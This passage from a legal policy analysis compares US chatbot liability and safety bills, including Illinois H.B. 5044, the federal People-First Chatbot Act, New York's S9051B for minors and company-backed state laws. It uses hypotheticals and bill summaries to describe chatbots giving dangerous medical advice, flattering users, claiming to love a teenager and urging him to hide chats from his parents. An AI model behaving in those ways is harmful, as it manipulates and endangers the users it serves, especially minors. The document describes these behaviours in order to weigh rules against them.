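Telling participants how their percentages would affect compensation rarely changed their answers. That suggests a jury might not lower Ruth's share just to keep her below the 50% limit. But the participants answered alone and online, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study of real verdicts that found juries in states with a similar limit were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50%.

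H.B. 5044 would reduce this risk for Ruth if courts applied the *Coney* rule. The sponsor could make that certain by stating that the provider is responsible for its chatbot's errors when a jury divides the fault.

### A small pharmacy with a rented chatbot

Now suppose Ruth got the advice from a chatbot on the website of a pharmacy with six employees. The pharmacy rents the chatbot from a software firm, which built it on a large developer's model. H.B. 5044 would make the pharmacy liable because it made the chatbot available, even though the pharmacy could not inspect or retrain the model.

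The American Innovators Network, which represents about 30 technology start-ups, opposed H.B. 5044 partly for this reason. Its representative, Zach Kahn, said at the hearing that broad strict liability could hurt small companies disproportionately. In *It's just a bill*, Miller (2026) quotes the network's director, Jeremy Kudon, warning more generally that Illinois could create a "compliance puzzle" that only rich corporations could solve. H.B. 5044 itself sets almost no compliance tasks, so its cost to a small business would come mainly from lawsuits and insurance.

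Representative Daniel Didech replied that even the smallest carmaker has to install seat belts, The Center Square reports. That is a good argument for requiring particular safety features, but it is less convincing for H.B. 5044. A carmaker that installs seat belts knows it has complied, while the pharmacy could take every recommended precaution and still be liable.

Like New Jersey, Illinois lets some sellers leave a case by identifying the manufacturer. Warnick calls this the "innocent-seller dismissal" and expects the pending bills to make it harder for companies to leave cases early. H.B. 5044 doesn't address whether the pharmacy could use this dismissal.

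If the pharmacy had to stay in the case, it might have to pay more than its share of the fault. In ordinary Illinois injury cases, any liable defendant can owe all of the medical costs, but a defendant less than 25% at fault owes only its own share of the other damages. If $120,000 of Ruth's $200,000 loss is medical bills and the jury finds the pharmacy 10% at fault, the pharmacy could owe $128,000, which is all the medical bills plus 10% of the remaining $80,000. It could then try to recover most of that from the software firm and the developer.

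Its contract might prevent that. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the companies behind a chatbot can negotiate who bears the cost. The Future of Life Institute argues that leading developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses with little ability to test the model. The second account is more realistic for a six-person pharmacy, which would probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

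The institute's model bill would void any contract term that made the pharmacy cover the developer's liability. It would hold the pharmacy liable only if the model was defective and the pharmacy's own conduct helped cause the harm. Developers would also have to keep safety records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. These rules would give Ruth some of the evidence she needs without making companies pay when nothing was wrong with the model.

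Another Illinois proposal, S.B. 3590, would protect the pharmacy more directly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a business that deploys an AI system would take on the developer's liability only if it substantially changes the system, or if it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the system against the terms of an express warranty. A pharmacy that added only its logo would not take on that liability, but it might if it reconfigured the chatbot to give dosing advice.

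That protection should not cover a pharmacy's own carelessness. As BSA told Maryland legislators, the business using an AI system is usually best placed to know how people use it and what they complain about. If the pharmacy left its chatbot running after earlier customers reported dangerous advice about their pills, Ruth should be able to sue the pharmacy for negligence.

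## The People-First Chatbot Act in Congress and the risk of federal preemption

Congress could apply the model bill's rules in every state or stop New Jersey from applying them. On 9 July 2026, two House Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Greg Casar of Texas, introduced the model bill as H.R. 9619, the People-First Chatbot Act. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, according to the Consumer Federation of America.

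The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. wtfvote.us' *To require artificial intelligence chatbot providers to provide data privacy and security* (2026), a tracking page, lists that referral as the latest action. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, which makes a hearing more likely.

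Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans' Privacy* (2026) lists endorsements from groups as different as the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. It also lists one AI company, Bria, which praises the disclosure rules but does not mention liability in its statement.

### What the federal bill changes

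The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) draws on both the January and June texts and adds several rules of its own.

| | Model bill, June text | People-First Chatbot Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Any system that simulates conversation | Excludes those confined to a narrow purpose |
| Parental consent | Below 13 or 18, as the state chooses | Below 18 |
| Deleting chats | Within 5 years | Within 5 years, or when the user asks |
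| Risk assessment | No set frequency | Monthly |
| Customer service | No separate rule | Disclose the chatbot; offer a human in the United States |
| Chatbots count as products | Yes | No such clause |
| Duty to prevent injury | Yes | No such clause |
| Liability to users despite reasonable care | Yes | Yes |
| Damages for data violations | $5,000 each, or actual losses if greater | Up to $10,000 each, or actual losses if greater |
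| Main public enforcer | State attorney general | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

The right to have chats deleted is the most useful addition. Ruth could write about her father's death and make her provider erase the messages the next day. But the right has no exception for records that a court may need, so the sponsors should add one.

The age for parental consent is harder to defend, because a provider would need a parent's agreement before answering a 15-year-old's homework question. The bill does let a provider use a child's age, without consent, to switch off dangerous features.

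The federal bill's profiling provision returns to the January text's wider scope, covering personality and behaviour, but it restricts only the use of a label. A provider could apparently classify Ruth as an impulsive shopper, as long as it used the label only in ways she had asked for.

Under the narrower definition of a chatbot, most of the bill would not apply to the furniture shop if its assistant can discuss only deliveries. The same definition undermines the new customer service rule, which covers only systems that count as chatbots under the bill. Customers would have a right to reach a human when using a more capable assistant, but not when using one limited to deliveries. The rule also requires an immediate transfer and makes no allowance for a small shop that is closed at night.

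### Who could sue, and for how much

The federal liability rule is shorter than the model's. A user who suffers an "injury in fact" through using a chatbot could sue the provider for actual damages, even if the provider took all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. Unlike the model, the federal bill expressly states this right to sue. The federal bill does not mention a defect.

The People-First Chatbot Act could be more useful than A5607 to someone in New Jersey. A court might read A5607 as requiring proof of a defect because of the state's Product Liability Act, but a state statute cannot add that requirement to a federal claim. The federal bill also does not declare chatbots to be products, so it would not by itself take away users' negligence claims under New Jersey law.

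The rule still leaves out bystanders. It also does not specify whether a family can bring a deceased user's claim. That omission is serious because supporters justify the bill partly by pointing to suicides.

Families might rely on a second right to sue, which belongs to any "person injured" by a breach of the data, disclosure or safety rules. If a companion app left on a feature it should have disabled for a 15-year-old, and she attempted suicide as a result, the provider would owe at least $250,000 on top of her actual losses. The minimum would be $100,000 if the feature had made her emotionally dependent, and $50,000 for the failure to disable it alone. The model bill sets no fixed damages for such breaches.

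In the earlier example, Ruth's provider commits three data violations and misses 20 hourly notices. Under the federal bill, she could receive up to $30,000 for the data violations and $10,000 for the notices, or $40,000, twice the model bill's figure. A court could multiply that by five, to $200,000, if the provider had acted knowingly. But the federal bill does not declare every violation an injury, as the model bill does, so Ruth might recover nothing for notices she did not need.

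### A regulator with its own view of state laws

The FTC would have 12 months to write the rules on notices, risk assessments and dangerous features. The model bill gives state attorneys general no deadline. The FTC could also seek penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation.

State attorneys general could sue too, but not while a federal case against the same company over the same violations was pending. A lenient FTC could therefore delay a stricter state's lawsuit by filing first. Users could still sue on their own, which makes the private right of action an important safeguard.

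The bill would also hamper the FTC. It keeps the model bill's wiretap rule, and federal law reserves wiretap orders for criminal investigations. The FTC brings civil cases, so it could not get a wiretap order to obtain chats. An exception for regulators, with limits on what they may do with the chats, would solve this.

### EPIC's support for two federal bills

EPIC (2026) applauded Foushee and Casar on 10 July and said their legislation "was built" on the model bill. Kara Williams said the legislation "tackles the root of the chatbot problem" by restricting the exploitation of data and making companies accountable for harm. The announcement repeats EPIC's slogan that chatbots are "products, not people", although the federal bill omits the clause that would make them products under the law.

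EPIC also supports the Youth AI Privacy Act, a narrower bill with better prospects that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in March. According to EPIC (2026), it would limit manipulative chatbot design, ban advertising to minors through chatbots and protect minors' data from use in training. In a letter of 4 August, EPIC and more than a dozen other groups urged the Senate Commerce Committee to advance the bill.

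The committee advanced the Youth AI Privacy Act by voice vote the next day, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. But before the vote, senators removed the bill's private right of action. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) acknowledged that loss and other weakened provisions but said the bill's "underlying message remains strong".

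EPIC was evidently willing to accept a bipartisan bill that only officials could enforce. This was a substantial concession, because EPIC's own model bill lets users sue.

The bill has opponents in the tech industry and among privacy advocates. CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, argued that parents should take the lead with tools they already have, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*. SAN's *The privacy paradox* reports that some privacy advocates fear the bill would create a huge database of user information. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full Senate and the House and get the president's signature.

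### How Congress could undo A5607

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also write a preemption clause that expressly displaces state laws on a subject. A clause can set a floor, which lets states add stronger protections, or a ceiling, which does not. If Congress gave providers five years to delete chats and barred states from requiring faster deletion, New Jersey could not enforce its two-year limit.

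Small differences in the wording of a federal law could decide whether A5607's liability rule survived. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a heart catheter burst. Congress had barred states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices, and the US Supreme Court held that this blocked most lawsuits over the design of devices that federal regulators had individually approved. Congress had written no such clause for prescription drugs, and a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court allowed a musician who had lost an arm to sue over a drug's federally approved warning label.

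A federal AI law that barred state "requirements" for chatbots could therefore block injury claims even if it didn't mention lawsuits. Its sponsors could avoid this by expressly preserving state liability law.

Section 7 of H.R. 9619 preserves state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal one. It is unclear whether a court would compare whole laws or individual provisions. A5607 is stricter than H.R. 9619 on how long companies may keep chats, but its damages are lower and its official summary mentions no right to deletion. Comparing individual provisions would be safer for state laws, because one weak clause could not endanger the rest of the law.

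### Executive action since December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

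The order's exception for child safety is narrow. It prevents the president's advisers from proposing that Congress override state child safety laws. It does not stop the task force from suing over such laws or protect a state's broadband money. A5607 would fit the exception only partly, because most of its protections also cover adults.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how EPIC responded to each federal move. Four days after the order, EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and EPIC called the proposal "light on protection". On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted"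 where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

Butler is right about the president, whose orders direct federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. EPIC's statement about the FTC is a little too broad, since a formal FTC rule can override a state law that directly conflicts with it. But a policy statement is not a formal rule, and in *Wyeth* the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar declaration by the Food and Drug Administration that its decisions preempted state lawsuits.

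The FTC's theory would also be hard to apply to A5607. Trump's order asked the agency to address state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful outputs. Most of A5607 concerns data and injuries, and its ban on posing as a professional targets deception, which the FTC polices.

Federal pressure can influence state law even without a court victory. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notices. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had already postponed the original act. But New Jersey's governor would have to consider the cost of a similar lawsuit, and the possible loss of broadband money, before signing A5607.

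### From a three-year freeze to a floor

Congress has several times considered overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

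Their later FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It preserved generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that deploy AI. A5607's limits on data and its liability rule would probably have survived. Its monthly risk assessments were more likely to be preempted, at least for a company like OpenAI that develops its own chatbot, because they protect adults as well as minors and require companies to publish information.

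In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in asking the Senate for strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November, takes that approach and would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal standard.

Two more proposals had appeared by 4 December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and calls this a remarkable political shift. All three deal with the most advanced AI models rather than with advertising or chat logs, and none is law. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so it is uncertain how many Republicans would accept a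 federal minimum that states could exceed.

A bill on children's safety posed a more direct threat to chatbot laws. In March 2026, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the KIDS Act, which includes rules for chatbots, 28 to 24. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reports that Democrats objected to the bill's preemption language and all voted against it. Trump's order exempted child safety laws from his advisers' proposals, but Congress could still preempt those laws.

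### The argument over fifty sets of rules

In the order, Trump argued that state regulation creates "50 different regulatory regimes" that start-ups find especially hard to comply with. CCIA also wants one national set of rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Supporters of federal preemption have a good point about duplicated work. If all 50 states passed a law like A5607 and each attorney general chose different metrics for the monthly risk assessment, a provider would have to complete 600 assessments a year for one chatbot. A large company could afford that, but a start-up with ten employees might not be able to.

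The argument is weaker for rules that a company can satisfy by following the strictest state. A provider that deletes chats after two years complies with both New Jersey's limit and the ten-year limit in Vermont's bill. Differences in liability are also not new, since ladder manufacturers have long sold the same ladder in states with different product liability laws.

Supporters of state laws reply that states are acting because Congress has not, and the record supports them. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump's order called for challenges to state laws before a national standard existed to replace them. If the task force had won every challenge, companies would have had fewer rules to follow, but users would have gained no new federal protection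 in return.

A federal floor would give users that protection, but state laws would still differ because each state could add its own rules. Congress could reduce the duplication by setting one national format for notices and risk assessments, while letting states impose stricter limits on data and decide who pays for injuries. A start-up could then run one assessment a month instead of 50, and New Jersey could keep the parts of A5607 that matter most to someone like Ruth.

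## Rival approaches: New York's law for minors and company-drafted bills

No state has enacted the model bill, but legislators have had many other drafts to choose from. The latest edition of Gluck and Fryc's tracker lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. New York has banned certain chatbot features for minors. Several other states have passed milder bills, some with Google's support.

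Many of these bills build on California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the law requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is not human, have a plan for users in a mental health crisis, and give minors extra protection, such as reminders to take breaks. According to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, companies must also take "reasonable measures" against harmful content, and users can sue for $1,000 per violation. SB 243 has no equivalent of the model bill's limits on training and advertising.

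### What New York bans

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) says the sponsors wrote the bill with state Attorney General Letitia James, whose office will enforce it.

S9051B covers much more than companion chatbots, though news reports describe it as a law about them. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as generative AI that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes ChatGPT and most AI tutors. The furniture shop's chatbot would be exempt only if it could not discuss anything beyond customer service. Similar exemptions cover research and technical tools, and systems that a business uses internally.

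The law lists twelve kinds of feature that a provider may not offer to minors. Four involve posing as a person:

- Suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has emotions
- Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- Deceiving minors about the fact that it is a machine

Another four can make a user more attached to the chatbot:

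- Flattery
- Unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago
- Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails

Three concern dangerous content:

- Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- Encouraging secrecy, isolation or a refusal to seek help
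- Sexually explicit material

The last category lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

The bans on dangerous content are the easiest to justify, but several of the others could prohibit harmless replies. The Business Council, an employers' group, objected to an earlier draft in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, giving the example of a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer." The final text drops that draft's ban on words like "I" and "me", but the tutor's remark could still count as a personal opinion or as flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

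Two of the bans could make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a 15-year-old writes on Monday that she wants to die, and on Wednesday she asks the same chatbot about painkillers. Read literally, the law stops the chatbot from using what she wrote on Monday. Asking how she feels might also break the ban on unprompted questions about emotions. New York's earlier law on AI companions, still in force, requires companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but a chatbot that can't use Monday's message may not detect the crisis. The model bill's limit on profiling has an exception for users' safety, and New York's law for minors needs one too.

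### Who enforces the New York law

Only the attorney general can sue under S9051B. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation, five times the amount in A5607. A court can also order a company to give up its profits from a violation and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it.

The draft that the Business Council opposed would also have let injured people sue, and would have presumed that the chatbot caused a minor's self-harm unless the company showed otherwise. The model bill has no such presumption, so on this point New York's draft would have helped families more. New York's final law has neither provision. Families can still sue for ordinary negligence, and a breach of the new law might help them show that the company was careless.

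New York's law is clearer than A5607 about where it applies. It protects users who are physically in New York, so providers will have to know roughly where their users are.

### Whether adults must prove their age

New York's law requires a provider to establish that a user is an adult only before offering one of the listed features, so a provider could skip the check and give everyone the restricted version. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) describes the requirement more broadly, reporting that companies must verify users' ages.

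Few large providers are likely to do that, because the list includes things adults expect from a chatbot. If Ruth wants her chatbot to remember what she wrote last week about her health, the provider must first check her age.

A provider may rely on a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. The provider must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either avoid government identity documents or keep the user anonymous. It may use the information only for the check and must delete it immediately afterward, unless another law requires the provider to keep it.

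The Business Council objects that the rule puts adults "behind an age verification wall" and makes companies collect sensitive data about everyone. FIRE, a free-speech group, made a similar complaint about S 5668, another New York bill. The deletion rule answers part of this objection, but the alternative to an identity document may be a face scan, which many people wouldn't prefer. Someone who wants to ask about an illness or a violent partner may give up when asked to verify their age. The model bill's "should know" standard burdens these users less because it doesn't require a check.

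The Business Council also calls the law contradictory, because it requires age checks but defines a protected minor as someone the company *actually knows* to be under 18. The two rules can work together. A provider must use a permitted method to check ages, but it does not break the law if that method misclassifies a 16-year-old as an adult. If the 16-year-old later mentions her ninth-grade homework, however, the provider could argue that it still doesn't actually know her age, a defense the model bill would not allow.

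### Can rules for minors backfire?

The case for New York's approach is that it can stop a dangerous design before anyone is hurt. The attorney general can act against an app that tells a 13-year-old to keep their chats secret, without proving that the app caused an injury. Yanes cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. These figures show that many teenagers would be exposed to a harmful design, though not how many were harmed.

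Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, warns in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that rules of this kind can be counterproductive. The group was writing about other proposals, including a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors. It argued that broad age limits deprive teenagers of useful tools and let companies "operate freely" as long as they keep children out, which gives the companies less reason to make their chatbots safe for everyone.

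New York avoids part of this problem because it bans features rather than access. A provider can offer teenagers a restricted version, an approach that Public Knowledge called prudent when Character.AI tried it. But Character.AI later ended open-ended chats for users under 18. A small company might make the same choice in New York, since excluding teenagers is cheaper than building a chatbot that never flatters them or offers an opinion. CCIA (2026), which asked Hochul to veto the bill, predicted that some minors would turn to foreign or unregulated companion apps. It wanted the law to cover only children under 13.

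The warning about adults applies fully to New York's law, S9051B. Once a provider has checked that Ruth is an adult, the law does not restrict what its chatbot may do to her. Under the law, the chatbot could flatter her, claim to love her and tell her not to see a doctor, though other laws might apply.

A5607 would protect Ruth, but it could lead companies to exclude teenagers. Character.AI's restrictions followed lawsuits, not an age-check law, and a company that is liable for injuries even if it was careful has a strong reason to turn away its most vulnerable users. Public Knowledge also worries that liability would discourage small teams from releasing open-source models, which others can adapt in ways the original developer can't control. The model bill's broad definition of "provider" doesn't ease that concern.

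### The bills that companies helped to shape

In September 2026, NPR reported that Google and other companies had helped draft state chatbot bills. Six months earlier, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had identified a group of closely related bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. Google publicly supported the ones in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska.

All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed. They typically required companies to remind users that the chatbot was not human, prevent replies that could prompt suicidal thoughts, report crisis referrals to the state, and keep sexual content away from minors.

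But they were easier on companies than Oregon's law. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which Transformer notes could have exempted popular chatbots from Meta and Google. Colorado's bill, as introduced, also excluded app stores and search engines that only give access to a chatbot (Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263*). Under the model bill, an app store might count as a provider.

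The bills also limited lawsuits, and the strictest limits left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition told Transformer that some attorneys general lack the staff and money for this. Still, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

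The protections for minors had gaps too. Arizona's applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a child who used a chatbot without an account would not have had them. Hawaii's draft required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor.

### What the companies answer

Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's part in writing the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google discusses individual provisions with legislators and has been "consistent on what they want to see". He also thought Hawaii's rules on minors went too far, because a company can't verify age without invading privacy.

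Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, described a familiar "playbook" in which lobbyists supply the text of a bill and use other groups to make it look popular. EPIC and its partners also supply bill text, which is not improper in itself, but they put their names on their model bill, so legislators know who wrote it. Companies that supply text should be equally open.

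Google openly supported Hawaii's bill, testifying for it alongside the state's education and health departments (Hawaii State Legislature's *STAND. COM. REP. NO. 2388*). Legislators extended some of the original draft's limits, including one on profiling users to manipulate them, from minors to everyone (Hawaii State Legislature's *STAND. COM. REP. NO. 3078*). NetChoice objected that the bill had become "a stand-alone privacy law". According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), Hawaii's enacted law is the only one of the twelve without exemptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses.

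### A modest law that passes

These bills have been far more successful than the model bill. Gluck and Fryc record that Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho enacted theirs. Nebraska's looked likely to die in committee, but in April the state enacted a Conversational AI Safety Act through another bill. The only one to fail was Arizona's, which the governor vetoed.

That record is a good argument for the approach, because a crisis protocol that takes effect next year may save more lives than a stronger bill that never leaves committee. Some of the laws are also broader than their critics suggest. Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Chatbot laws* that those in Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska cover chatbots generally, not only companions.

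The laws also give companies a clearer idea of what to do. Colorado requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with minors. Tobey and colleagues report that in August the state's attorney general proposed rules for judging those measures. The factors include which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the company tested its chatbot, monitored it and fixed problems. A careful company could therefore show that it had complied, whereas under A5607 it would have no such assurance against an injured user's claim.

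Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance fears that weak laws will make legislators "feel like they did their job" and move on. Hawaii's amendments show that legislators can strengthen a bill before passing it. A modest law also does not always end the debate, since New York passed its much tougher law less than a year after its first one took effect.

### How common each kind of rule is

Gluck and Fryc's tracker describes the state bills that passed at least one chamber. In the August edition, 19 of the 27 such bills from 2026 required notices that the chatbot was not human or reminders to take a break. Two of the other eight dealt with toys.

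Of the 15 bills from 2026 in a spring copy of the tracker on Student Privacy Compass (2026), 14 required notices or reminders, but only five would let individuals sue.

Age checks are unusual as well. In March FPF found that few of the bills making progress would set up a robust system for them. Of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared in September, only Colorado's and Georgia's required companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia's did so only in proportion to the risk of sexual content. New York's new law goes considerably further.

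Limits on data are also in the minority, and some of the best-known come from the model bill. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) reports that only a small subset of bills would restrict training on minors' data, and it lists Vermont's H.784 as one of three examples of training limits. FPF's example of limits on collecting, sharing or selling chats is Maryland's S.B. 827. Both bills came from the model, and both failed. Legislators have mostly passed notice requirements, which cost companies little, and have been much more reluctant to restrict what companies do with chats.

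### The approaches compared

The last column describes the typical bill in the group that Transformer identified, before later amendments.

| | A5607 | New York S9051B | California SB 243 | Company-backed bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Chatbots generally, including a shop's | Generative AI that gives adaptive replies, except limited-purpose tools | Companion chatbots | Conversational AI, usually except chatbots inside another service |
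| Which users | All ages | Minors; adults need an age check for listed features | All ages, with extra protection for minors | All ages, with extra protection for minors |
| Main duties | Limit use of chats, assess risks monthly, prevent injury to users | Keep twelve kinds of feature from minors | Give notices, respond to crises, protect minors from sexual content | Give notices, respond to crises, report to the state, protect minors from sexual content |
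| Who can sue | Attorney general and harmed users | Attorney general | Harmed users | Usually only the attorney general |
| Is reasonable care a defence? | No, but users may have to prove a defect | Only for mistakes about age | Largely, where the duty is to take reasonable measures | Often, for the same reason |

Of the four approaches, only A5607 is designed to compensate Ruth if her chatbot's wrong advice leads to a heart attack. New York's law does not protect adults, and the other two deal mainly with notices, suicide and sexual content.

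If a companion app told Leo, who is 15, that it loved him and that he should hide their conversations from his parents, New York's attorney general could sue immediately. A5607 does not specifically ban such messages, so New Jersey's attorney general would first have to write rules that covered them. But if Leo became seriously ill as a result, A5607 would let his family seek damages, while any penalty under New York's law would go to the state.

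New Jersey could protect both of them by adding a few of New York's clearest bans to A5607, such as the bans on encouraging secrecy and discouraging a child from seeking help. It could also adopt New York's exemption for customer service chatbots that can't discuss anything else, so the furniture shop wouldn't have to do monthly risk assessments.
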